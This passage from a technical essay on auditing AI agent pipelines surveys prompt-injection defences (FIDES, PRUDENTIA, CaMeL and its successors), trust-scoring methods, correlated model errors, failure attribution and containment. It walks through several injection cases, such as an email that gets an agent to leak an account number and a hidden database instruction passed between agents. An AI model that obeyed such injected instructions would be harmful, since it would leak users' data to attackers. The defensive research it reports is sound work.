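Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model and checks off, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either agent. The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them by hand and ruled them out.

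The zero is partly a result of the labeling, which marked a data field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A company using FIDES has to predict which fields attackers will use, and it isn't protected if it labels a dangerous field as trusted.

The checks also prevented many legitimate tasks. These are the completion rates without attacks:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
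|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

With checks, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks on average than the basic agent, and 16 points more with o1, a model better at reasoning. Current models would probably use the variables more skilfully than either. But a better model can't recover all the lost tasks, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

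In *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), Microsoft announced FIDES as an experimental feature of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. This version treats a tool's output as trusted if the developer forgets to label the tool, so it would accept the price tool's output unless someone had labelled that tool. The evidence scale does the opposite and scores a missing record as 0. Microsoft has asked developers whether unlabelled tools should count as untrusted instead.

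### Strengths and weaknesses of the minimum

The weakest-link rule needs no probabilities, which helps because few companies have good estimates of how often a step goes wrong. If the grades were probabilities, the minimum would still be an upper limit on the chance that every step is sound. The rule also prevents a company from hiding a weak step among strong ones. Adding ten steps at grade 3 to the laptop purchase would raise its average grade from 1.6 to 2.5, but its minimum would stay at 0.

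However, the company can raise the minimum by leaving the weak step out of the graph. If the harness never logs the price request, the remaining steps give the order a 1. An auditor who has only the harness's log can't detect this, as Zhao's argument about missing entries shows. A grade of 1 therefore means "at most 1" unless other evidence shows that the list of steps is complete.

The minimum also doesn't reflect how many steps are weak. An order with grades of 3, 0, 1, 1 and 3 gets the same result as one with five zeros. If several steps tie for the lowest grade, a company that fixes only one of them gets no credit. SLSA avoids this problem by not making a package's level depend on its dependencies. The auditor can partly solve it by reporting the number of steps at the lowest grade alongside the result.

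A step that influences the output slightly counts as much as one that decides it. If the agent took only a supplier's opening hours from an unverified web page, the order would get a 0, just as if the page had supplied the price. The rule has to cover every step that influences the final decision, not only those that support it, because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it. For example, an attacker's hidden instruction can determine what the agent does without providing any support for the decision.

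Long runs are the most serious practical problem. If each step independently has a 5 percent chance of having no record, a run of 20 steps has a 64 percent chance of a grade of 0, and a run of 100 steps has a chance of more than 99 percent. Security researchers call the corresponding spread of labels "label creep" or "over-tainting". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end point, where every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that label creep can make agents unusable unless developers find safe, automatic ways to relax labels.

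### Tracking influence more finely

One response is to work out which inputs affected the result. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after the run. It looks for copied text, then for passages with a similar meaning. If it finds neither, it uses a language model to assess whether the agent would have taken the same action if the suspect input had been replaced with something neutral. It also tracks data that an agent saves in one session and uses in another.

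NeuroTaint was tested on 400 scenarios. In 200 of them, an untrusted source actually influenced an action. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these cases and raised 16 false alarms. A comparison system based on FIDES detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to FIDES, which is meant to block anything that might be unsafe. It treats any path from an untrusted source to an action as influence, so false alarms are expected. Of its 92 misses, 40 came from four agent frameworks on which it flagged nothing, perhaps because it didn't connect to them properly. NeuroTaint also uses its own benchmark, built around the kinds of influence the tool was designed to find.

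For an auditor, a miss is worse than a false alarm, because it removes a weak step from the calculation and raises the grade without good reason, while a false alarm leaves the grade lower than it needs to be. NeuroTaint missed 6.5 percent of the real cases, mostly where the agent had paraphrased the source several times. An auditor who uses it to raise a grade needs a complete log and has to trust its similarity thresholds and the judgement of another language model.

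Costa and colleagues describe a more reliable method by Siddiqui and colleagues, which identifies the inputs that matter and then regenerates the answer from those inputs alone. The new answer can't copy anything from the inputs left out. But the system has to do this before the agent acts, so the method can't help an auditor afterward.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that express how much information an output carries about each source. These would distinguish a copied paragraph from a passing mention, but they wouldn't show how much the information mattered, since the choice between Birch and Alder would still count as one bit.

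### Endorsing data after a check

Endorsement means raising the rating of data after a specified check. The MITRE report describes an early version, in which a program may read any file and keep its own level if somebody verifies that it checks what it reads. Anyone relying on the result then has to trust the check and whoever carries it out.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents PRUDENTIA, a system in which the user can endorse untrusted data. Suppose an untrusted email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which requires a consequential action. Under FIDES, the user would have to approve all ten actions, whereas with PRUDENTIA the user can endorse the email once and the agent then works through the list. PRUDENTIA also gives the model information about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them.

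On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini, PRUDENTIA completed 59.1 percent of tasks without human help, compared with 50.1 percent for FIDES and 24.3 percent for a basic agent that needs approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8 across the benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks. PRUDENTIA also blocked every attack on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites, where 15 to 61 percent of attacks succeeded against the basic agent, depending on the model and site. However, the agent only had to post a comment or upvote a post in the WASP tasks, so it never had to read untrusted text.

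Kolluri and colleagues ran these tests without human participants and assumed that a user would approve legitimate requests and stop malicious ones. But Yan's participants let many overreaching actions through even when they judged each one separately. Endorsement reduces the number of requests but, as with batch approvals, one careless answer can let ten harmful actions through.

An automatic check avoids fatigue but can still make mistakes. Costa and colleagues note that a system could upgrade a document after a classifier finds no prompt injection in it, but warn that relying on such detectors could weaken the guarantees. Kolluri and colleagues cite a study in which researchers easily bypassed a dozen such probabilistic defences.

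A narrow check is easier to defend. If a second source confirms a price of $1,100, the company can endorse that number, but not the accompanying product description. The audit trail should record what the check covered, who or what performed it, and the grades before and after. Otherwise a reader who sees a grade of 2 can't tell whether it came from evidence about the step or from someone's decision to accept the data. In the laptop purchase, the employee's edit can't count as an endorsement of the comparison, because nothing shows that she checked the text she left unchanged.

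### Keeping weak data in a separate branch

A company can also divide the work among several agents, so that poor data affects only the results that need it. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using labels for sensitive data, which spread in the same way as low integrity grades. They measured the share of tool calls that ended up with such a label.

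The layout of the system affected the share of labelled calls. When agents had to pass messages through intermediaries, the intermediaries picked up the labels too. In tasks of 20 tool calls, four of them sensitive, routing everything through a central agent added about 5 percentage points to the share, compared with direct links. Using more agents lowered the share, and so did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them.

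But more agents also mean more connections to monitor. If every agent can talk directly to every other, 5 agents have 10 connections and 20 agents have 190. Even the best layout couldn't stop the labels from spreading, because some calls depended on sensitive results. The simulation used no language model, and its agents kept every label they picked up, so the figures are more useful for comparing layouts than for estimating how much a real system would lose.

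Separate branches help only if the harness keeps them apart. If two agents share a memory or a file that the graph doesn't show, the auditor will give one of them too high a grade. In the laptop purchase, a separate branch for prices could protect other work in the same run, such as a report on which suppliers the company has approved. It couldn't raise the grade of the order, because the agent needs the prices to choose a supplier.

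## Estimating the probability that the whole chain is sound

The auditor can tell from a grade of 0 that the evidence for the laptop order has a gap, but not how likely the order is to be right. An insurer setting a premium needs that probability. The probabilistic rule calculates it from an estimate for each step and how the steps' failures depend on one another.

A step is sound if its result is good enough for the steps that use it. An auditor might estimate the probability that each step is sound as 0.99 for the supplier list, 0.95 for the prices, 0.90 for the comparison, 0.97 for the employee's edit and 0.99 for the order. These numbers are invented, and getting real ones is the hardest part of the method.

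### Upper and lower limits for a chain

If the steps fail independently, the chance that all five are sound is the product of the individual chances:

0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.99 ≈ 0.81

Independence is a strong assumption, but the auditor can still set limits without it. The chances of failure are 0.01, 0.05, 0.10, 0.03 and 0.01, which add up to 0.20. The chance that at least one step fails cannot exceed this sum, and it equals the sum only if no two steps ever fail in the same purchase. The whole chain is therefore sound with a probability of at least 0.80. It also can't be sound more often than its least reliable step, so the probability is at most 0.90. For *n* steps with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, these limits, the Fréchet bounds, are

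max(0, Σ*p* − (*n* − 1)) ≤ P(all steps sound) ≤ min *p*

The upper limit is the lowest step probability, which is also what the weakest-link rule gives. Applied to probabilities, that rule gives the most optimistic answer consistent with the estimates, though people choose it because it seems cautious. The chain reaches 0.90 only if every other failure happens in a purchase where the comparison also fails.

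The limits are close together here because the chain is short and its steps are reliable. For 20 steps at 0.95 each, the limits widen to 0 and 0.95, and assuming independence gives a probability of 0.36.

If the auditor knows nothing about the price tool, the probability that it is sound could be anything from 0 to 1. A value of 0 would make the chain's probability 0, and even a value of 1 would leave it at no more than 0.90 because of the comparison. The range for the order is therefore 0 to 0.90, however good the other four estimates are.

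With good records of past runs, the auditor can account for dependence between steps by estimating the probability that each step is sound only from runs in which the earlier steps were sound. The probability that the whole chain is sound is exactly the product of these conditional probabilities. Suppose that in 100 past purchases the prices were wrong 5 times and the comparison was wrong 10 times, and that in 4 of those 10 the model had repeated a wrong price. Of the 95 purchases with correct prices, 89 had a sound comparison, so both steps were sound 89 percent of the time. Multiplying the overall rates, 0.95 and 0.90, gives 85.5 percent, because it counts the repeated errors against both steps.

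The chance that every step was sound can also be lower than the chance that the order was right. The employee may have caught a wrong price, for example, or two errors may have cancelled out.

### One graph, two calculations

A pipeline is rarely a simple chain, and two sources can stand in for each other. The database researchers Todd Green, Grigoris Karvounarakis and Val Tannen worked out a general treatment in *Provenance Semirings* (2007), which traces how the answer to a query depends on the rows of a database. They write the dependence as an algebraic expression in which multiplication joins inputs that were all necessary and addition joins alternatives. If the company has a second price source, *s*₂′, the expression for the laptop order is

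*s*₁ · (*s*₂ + *s*₂′) · *s*₃ · *s*₄ · *s*₅

A semiring is a set of values with an addition and a multiplication that follow most of the usual rules, though subtraction may be impossible. The auditor writes the expression once and then chooses what the two operations mean.

If multiplication means "take the minimum" and addition means "take the maximum", the expression gives the weakest-link grade. As before, adding a second price source with a grade of 2 raises the order's grade from 0 to 1. If multiplication is ordinary multiplication and addition still means "take the maximum", the same expression works on probabilities. With a second source at 0.98, it gives 0.84, the probability that every step on the better of the two routes is sound, assuming the steps are independent.

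Counting a step twice can lower the product but not the minimum. Suppose the agent used the first tool's prices twice, once for the comparison and once to fill in the order, so that *s*₂ appears twice in the expression. The product then includes the value 0.95 for *s*₂ twice and falls from 0.81 to 0.77, although only one price reply could have been wrong. A harness can therefore calculate the minimum during the run, but to calculate a probability, the auditor has to keep the whole expression and remove repetitions first.

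### Subjective logic

An estimate of 0.95 may come from a thousand audits or from a guess. To keep that difference visible, Jøsang, in *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities*, replaces the single number with an "opinion". It consists of belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, which add up to 1, together with a base rate *a*. The base rate is the probability someone would assume in *Belief Calculus* without any evidence. The expected probability is

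P = *b* + *a* · *u*

An auditor can calculate an opinion from past audits. With *r* good results and *s* bad ones, the mapping in Jøsang (2016), in *Subjective Logic*, is

*b* = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2)

The 2 is the weight of the starting assumption, so uncertainty is 1 before the first audit and shrinks as results come in. If all 18 audits of the price tool found correct prices, belief is 0.9, disbelief 0 and uncertainty 0.1. With a base rate of 0.5, the expected probability is 0.95. A tool with 189 correct prices and 9 wrong ones also gets 0.95, but its uncertainty is only 0.01 because the auditor has far more evidence of how often it makes mistakes.

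The auditor may have to rely on someone else's audits. Suppose a trade association reports the 18 good results, and the auditor has checked eight of its earlier reports and found them all accurate. The auditor's belief in the association is then 0.8, with an uncertainty of 0.2. In the simplest form of discounting, the auditor multiplies the association's belief and disbelief by 0.8 and assigns the rest to uncertainty:

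*b* = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, *d* = 0, *u* = 0.28

The expected probability falls to 0.86. Doubt about the association becomes uncertainty about the tool rather than disbelief in it, because an unreliable recommendation is not evidence that the tool is bad. If the report passes through a second intermediary with the same record, the expected probability falls to 0.79, and with enough intermediaries it ends up near the base rate.

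One weakness is that uncertainty depends only on the number of audits. Nine good results and nine bad ones give the same uncertainty as 18 good ones, although most people would feel less sure about the mixed record. Wang and Singh (2009) instead derive certainty from the probability distribution that the evidence implies, so conflicting results reduce it.

### When a second model checks the first

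When failures at different steps of a chain coincide, fewer purchases go wrong in total. But if the company asks a second model to review the comparison, coinciding failures make the review less useful, because it helps only when the second model is right where the first was wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that judge the same false claim. If they wrongly accept it with probabilities *e*₁ and *e*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both accept it with probability

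*e*₁*e*₂ + *ρ* √(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁) *e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

If two models have error rates of 10 and 5 percent, the probability that both are wrong is 0.5 percent if their errors are independent and 5 percent if the better model is wrong only when the other is. At a correlation of 0.25, which Gorbett and colleagues measured for models' written answers, the probability is 2.1 percent, about four times the independent figure.

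One study tested 15 open models on five sets of claims. Pairing models from different developers' families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 in one set of tests. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent, and with another way of reading the models' internal values, it rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The accuracy of the individual models mattered more than their family.

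Older results also show strong dependence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied over 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. A model that graded others also tended to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it marked the mistakes they shared as correct.

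Adding more reviewers doesn't help much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate. The number of independent votes in a panel of *k* judges with an average correlation of *φ* is about

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independent judges would have been wrong together on fewer than one. When the panel was unanimous, it was right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.99 percent for independent judges. The panel might do somewhat better on prices, because "wrong" here meant disagreeing with the majority of 100 people, and many of the sentences were ambiguous.

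Pairwise correlations may still understate the risk that all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), a study of 67 models, points out that no method of choosing among models can succeed on a question they all get wrong. It found that pairwise correlations underestimated the rate of such joint failures by a factor of 2.5 to 8.3 on open-ended mathematics, code and science questions. On multiple-choice questions, the joint failures almost disappeared.

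Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. The auditor asks both models whether Alder is cheaper than Birch and, separately, whether Birch is cheaper than Alder. If the prices differ, exactly one claim is true, so two models that accept both claims share an error. The share of such cases is a guaranteed minimum for how often the models agree on a false answer. This method misses cases where both models consistently name the wrong supplier as cheaper, and a model trained to answer such pairs consistently makes mostly those errors.

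### Finding the step that failed

To estimate a step's reliability from past runs, the company has to know which step was at fault when a purchase went wrong. Errors spread, and they often come to light in a later step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, describe a team of agents that named the wrong region as the one with the highest sales. One model that reviewed the run attributed the failure to a code error at step 6. An agent had actually fetched a file with the wrong date at step 2, and the mistake became apparent only at step 11.

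Researchers often test this kind of diagnosis on Who&When, a benchmark with 184 logs of failed runs. The task is to find the decisive error and the agent that made it. The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. According to *AUDITA*, the best methods in the original 2025 study identified the right agent in 53.5 percent of runs and the right step in 14.2 percent.

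Newer methods do better. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on over 2,000 failed runs. They had found the error in some runs by correcting one step at a time and continuing the run, and had inserted it themselves in others. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to map which steps used which information, trace the failure backwards, and pick at most four suspect steps. The model then judges whether correcting each one would have made the run succeed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) improves a small model and its harness together over ten rounds.

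The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the method isn't given the correct solution to the agents' task. The first pair of columns covers 58 runs of a human-designed system, and the second covers 126 runs of systems assembled by software.

| Method | Designed: agent | Designed: step | Assembled: agent | Assembled: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
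| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, asked directly | 60.3 | 10.3 | 65.9 | 22.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 63.8 | 20.7 | 63.7 | 37.3 |
| *CoEvo-RSI* | 68.4 | 29.3 | 62.2 | 44.7 |
| Liao and colleagues | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

Even the best of these methods picks the wrong step in half to two thirds of the runs. It identifies the right agent much more often than the right step, so a company could estimate the reliability of a whole sub-agent better than that of a single step inside it. Using a newer model doesn't necessarily help. Liao and colleagues got their results with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and three newer open models did worse with the same method.

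Scores on larger benchmarks are higher but harder to interpret. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying a successful run up to some point and then planting an error. *CoEvo-RSI* reports that Qwen3.8-Max found the right step 72.4 percent of the time on this benchmark. But planted errors can leave traces. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) built a simple word-based classifier that classified each step in isolation. In one subset of 311 runs, it found every planted error, while GPT-4.1, given the whole run, found 58.8 percent.

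On another benchmark, a similar classifier and GPT-4.1 tied at 50.3 percent overall. The classifier did better on planted errors, but on errors that agents had made on their own, it scored 20.0 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 54.5 percent. A company choosing a diagnostic tool should test it on real failures from the company's own agents.

People don't always agree on the decisive step either. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people labelled each of 486 failed runs. Their agreement was 0.91 on runs that averaged 29 steps, but 0.67 on programming runs that averaged 120, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats several answers as legitimate, and its benchmark records more than one expert's view of each failure.

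In many failures, more than one step is responsible. *AUDITA* tested a pipeline in which three models solved a problem, another combined their answers, and a last one verified the result. In 95 to 98 percent of the failures, the fault lay with both a solver and the combining model, which would have prevented the failure if it had worked correctly. In the laptop purchase, the employee is similarly responsible for a wrong price if she was supposed to check it. Blaming only the tool would make her step look more reliable than it is.

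*AUDITA* therefore assigns each party a degree of responsibility. Its average error was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a model asked to name a culprit. This advantage depends on being able to rerun the pipeline with a step changed. On Who&When, which has only static logs, a reduced version identified the right agent in 40.8 percent of runs and the right step in 32.1 percent, about as well as an ordinary model.

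### Objections to the numbers

An obvious objection is that people will make up the inputs and then trust the output because it looks precise. Safety engineers have debated this about assurance cases, which are structured arguments that use evidence to show a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some researchers propose assigning a number to each piece of evidence and calculating the confidence in the conclusion.

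Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed such proposals in 2017. They found that proponents usually supported them with an example that gave a plausible result rather than with experiments or historical data, and they constructed cases in which the techniques gave implausible results. They wanted more validation before anyone relied on these numbers to approve a critical system. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), still see a use for probabilities but argue that no single measurement can express confidence. They first check whether the argument is logically sound, and they record doubts and challenges separately.

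That order makes sense for agents too. If the agent could have bought more laptops with a company card that the log doesn't cover, the auditor has to deal with that gap before multiplying any probabilities.

Intervals partly address the problem of invented numbers. With the starting assumption above, 18 clean audits imply a 95 percent chance that the price tool's reliability is above 0.85, which is much less reassuring than an expected value of 0.95. The company would need about 300 clean audits to raise that lower limit to 0.99. Intervals can also reflect lost evidence. In *AUDITA*'s tests, deleting records widened the range for each party's responsibility, and the range still contained the true value in all 450 cases.

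A single number can also hide a default value. If the auditor knows nothing about the price tool and uses the base rate of 0.5, the five-step product is 0.43. A reader could mistake this for a finding about the purchase, although it depends mostly on the 0.5. The range of 0 to 0.90 is less convenient, but it doesn't hide the lack of evidence for step 2.

Another objection is that conditions change. If the provider replaces the model behind the name "M-2", earlier audits describe a different model. The company can restart its count after every change it learns of and give less weight to old results, but both steps raise the uncertainty again. It can also check its calibration. About 80 percent of the purchases it rated at about 0.8 should turn out to have been sound. But good calibration on familiar kinds of purchases doesn't guarantee good calibration on new kinds. Gorbett and colleagues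 trained a detector to pick out the shared errors among claims that two models accepted. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.82 on familiar kinds of data and 0.64 to 0.66 on new ones.

Adversaries raise the objection I find hardest to answer. A dishonest price tool can quote correct prices for months and then inflate the one that matters, so 18 clean audits may only show how it behaves when cheating isn't worthwhile. An adversary can also damage other parties' records. *AUDITA* simulated 600 incidents in which insiders with valid keys arranged their own actions so that an innocent party became a real cause of the harm. Every signature was valid, and *AUDITA* avoided blaming the victim only because it checked separately whether each party had broken a duty.

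The company can set a low base rate for any step whose operator would profit from an error. With a base rate of 0.1, an unaudited price tool gets 0.10 instead of 0.50. But after 18 clean audits it gets 0.91, compared with 0.95 under the original base rate, so an operator who plans to cheat later can soon overcome the low base rate. Unannounced audits make it harder to cheat selectively if the tool can't recognise them and they include large orders. If the company can't arrange such audits, the tool's good record on small orders is little evidence about a large one, and the estimate for the laptop purchase should still be 0 to 0.90.

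## Confining a step that cannot be verified

An insurer can learn very little about the laptop order from a range of 0 to 0.90. Containment avoids the need for this estimate by limiting what an unattested step can read, change or cause. The company asks what the price tool could cause if its operator were dishonest, rather than how trustworthy the tool is. It can answer most of this question from its own settings, without the operator's help.

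The company sets the limits by assuming the worst about whatever it is confining. *Bounded Agents* (2026), which tests permission limits enforced by software outside the model, assumes that the model may request any action an attacker chooses. It cites a competition with 272,000 attempted prompt injections, in which attacks succeeded against all 13 leading models, at rates between 0.5 and 8.5 percent. A company that makes thousands of purchases can't count on its model to refuse every time.

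The company can contain the program in layers by isolating it, restricting its permissions and network access, accepting its output only as typed and validated data, and holding back its effects until someone has reviewed them or can reverse them.

### Isolation, permissions and network access

A sandbox prevents a program from reaching other files, other programs' memory or the company's keys. SLSA's Level 3 requires similar isolation for builds. Sandboxes suit code that the company runs itself, such as a script that adds up the offers. The price tool runs on its operator's servers, so the company can isolate only the small program that sends the request and receives the reply. It can also limit what that program sends, since a request that names only the laptop reveals less than one that includes the quantity and the department.

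Permissions and network rules limit what an agent can do after it reads something hostile. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an agent that looks up its user's account number and then summarises an email. The email contains an instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it. If the model obeys, the attacker's server receives the number. A *fence* prevents this by making the software that checks tool calls permanently withdraw web access when the agent first reads untrusted text.

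Dongol's computer-checked proof shows that such a fence makes an agent "relatively secure" if it covers every tool that an injected instruction could use. Attackers then learn nothing from the agent that they couldn't learn from one with the same plan and a model that never obeys untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the model's responses to monitoring don't affect when it obeys. An injected call can still go through if the agent reads the email and then a secret before giving up its tools.

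The laptop agent can't give up its payment tool after reading the prices, because it still has to pay. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every call is trivially secure by this standard, so someone has to check separately whether the agent can still do its job. An approval can let the agent use a tool after reading untrusted text, but only if the approval names the exact arguments. If the user just approves "the next message", an injected instruction can make the agent use up that approval by sending private data, and the intended message never goes out.

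Web requests are easy to overlook because they seem like reading. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, replayed recorded agent runs under different rules. Asking the user before every write would have paused the attacker's action in 18 of the 29 successful attacks they could trace to a particular action. Also asking before the agent contacted an unlisted address, if it had already read any data, would have paused all 29. This added only nine prompts across 1,209 harmless runs, raising the total from 1,895 to 1,904. All the runs came from one older model, and a replay can't show whether users would have refused.

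### CaMeL's separation of plan and data

A typed output has a fixed form, such as a number or a name from a list. A field that accepts only a number cannot contain an instruction to email the customer database. Validation adds conditions on the value, such as a minimum and maximum.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, builds a whole agent around this separation. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe it in *CaMeLoT*, it works as follows:

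1. A planning model reads the user's trusted request and writes a plan, in the form of a short program in a restricted version of Python. It doesn't see the data that the tools will return.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It keeps the results in variables.
3. If the plan needs a fact from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a separate model that has no tools. This model returns its answer in the form the plan specifies, such as an email address.
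4. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and with who may read it, and tracks which values depend on which.
5. Before each tool call, a policy examines the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or blocks the call.

In one example plan, the agent reads the messages in a chat channel, has the separate model extract Bob's address from them, and sends him the words "Meeting at 3pm". An attacker who posts in the channel can't make the agent send another message, because the plan contains only one, but might still get the separate model to return the wrong address. A policy against sending to addresses from untrusted sources would block the message whether or not the address is Bob's.

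An example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) uses a looser policy, which accepts an untrusted address if the subject and body are trusted. Under this policy, an injection can't change the email's content, but it might change who receives it. The policy writer has to decide whether altered content or a wrong recipient is worse.

### CaMeL's results and its successors

*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) compares CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo with those of TACIT, a newer system whose model writes its plans as Scala code. The percentages are the share of tasks completed.

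| Model and system | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 of 963 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 of 963 |
| o4-mini, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 of 963 |
| o4-mini, TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 of 963 |

Both systems stopped almost every attack. CaMeL's completion rates depended heavily on the model, ranging from 1.4 to 74.3 percent on the travel tasks.

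In June 2026, *SecureClaw* (2026) reported a new run of CaMeL's released code. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, lets the model choose its next step after seeing each result. It completed 59 of the tasks, with a somewhat higher rate of successful attacks. The test used adapted code, so CaMeL's low score doesn't mean that it has become worse since 2025.

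The newest results, in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), concern agents that call other agents. In one test, every agent runs CaMeL. An orchestrator gets job applicants' details from a database agent, summarises them, and asks a notification agent to send the summary to Julie. The database contains an attacker's hidden instruction to email the details to an outside address. The instruction doesn't change the orchestrator's plan, but the orchestrator pastes the summary, including the instruction, into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treats the whole request as trusted and adds the outside email to its plan, so the attack succeeds.

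Multi-CaMeL extends CaMeL by splitting each request between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction, and the receiving agent's planning model can't read the variables. Across five models, with 949 attack cases each, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL.

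GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this benchmark without any of these protections, so the benchmark is no longer a hard test for strong models. Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off all policies on data, so their result shows that attackers couldn't add actions to a plan but doesn't rule out that they could corrupt a value within it.

*The LLMbda Calculus* points out that CaMeL's interpreter also misses some dependencies. Suppose a plan sets the supplier to Alder and changes it to Birch only if Birch's price is lower. If a false price prevents the change, "Alder" can keep its trusted tag even though untrusted data determined the choice. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw.

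With this protection, agents complete fewer tasks. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, applying CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average, and by another 0.85 points for the two strongest. Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data and couldn't add a step when a result made one necessary. In others, a sub-agent couldn't find the requested data and returned data for a different machine or period, which the calling agent's program then used. A price tool could cause the same error by returning the price of a similar laptop.

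Another weakness of CaMeL is that it checks each action only when the agent reaches it. If company rules require an approval before payment and the plan has no approval step, CaMeL detects the problem only at the payment, after the agent has made all its earlier calls. To address this, Nikolaou and colleagues developed CaMeLoT, which converts the plan into a finite set of states and checks every path through them before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model gets that path as feedback and can repair the plan. The method approximates loops, so it may reject some safe plans, and it leaves checks on actual values, such as prices, to CaMeL.

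*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to agents that operate a computer as a person would. The extended design restricts how the agent may call the separate model and adds redundant checks inside that model, but has no policies on data. The paper acknowledges that separating the models doesn't necessarily protect against manipulated data, which is the main risk from the price tool.

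### Holding back and reversing effects

A company can also let the agent prepare an action but delay its effect. *Cordon* (2026) treats an agent's work as a transaction, like one in a database. The transaction goes through only if it fits the user's intent, the agent's authority and the policy, its external effects are still waiting, and the system can restore the local data it changed. If the transaction fails, the system discards the local changes and never sends the waiting effects. Once a payment or email has gone out, *Cordon* can't roll it back, and the company can only record it or try to compensate for it.

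*POLAR* (2026) traces compensation to the Saga pattern, which Garcia-Molina and Salem described for databases in 1987. SagaLLM, a recent adaptation for agents, prepares a compensating action for each step beforehand and runs these actions in reverse order if something fails. In the laptop purchase, cancelling the order would compensate for placing it, though Alder might charge a fee.

An action can destroy the information needed to reverse it, so working out the reversal afterwards is often impossible. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore requires each tool to have *prepare*, *exec* and *reverse* steps. A tool that deletes a database first saves a copy so that the reverse step can restore it. Payments and external emails have no reverse step. When several agents work at once, *CoAgent* holds such an action back until every agent earlier in the order has committed its work.

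Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have recorded that state in full, the party undoing the action must be able to restore it without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. An order that has reached Alder fails the last two conditions, since Alder has to agree to cancel it and may already have packed the laptops. An order still waiting at the gateway meets all three, so a delay before payment is more useful to the company than a refund procedure.

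Even a successful undo can cause damage. In the file tests, restoring a saved copy brought back the original text but erased changes that another person had made since the agent's edit. Merging the versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but someone had to decide how to resolve overlapping edits.

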